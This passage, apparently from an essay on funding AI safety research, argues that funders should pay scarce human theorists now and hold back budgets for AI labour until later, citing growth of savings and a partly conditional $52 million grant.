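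Forethought also expects AI labour to be an unusually good use of money later. An organisation can hire only so many good theorists, but once an AI can do the job, the organisation can run as many copies as it can pay for. Savings can also grow in the meantime. The lowest growth rate the note reports for the effective altruism community, which funds much AI safety work, is 10% a year. At that rate, a sum is worth about 2.6 times as much after ten years.

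That is a good argument for saving money, but a funder can't save a theorist's time for later. Someone who doesn't get a grant this year will take another job, and the field loses a year of their experience. Scarce theorists are therefore worth paying now, while much of the budget for AI labour can wait. Coefficient Giving's grant already works partly like this, since $52 million of it depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution turns out to need. A funder of smaller projects could do the same by paying a theorist's salary from the start and releasing money for AI labour once a serious search has found no trivial solutions to the problem as the theorist has stated it.
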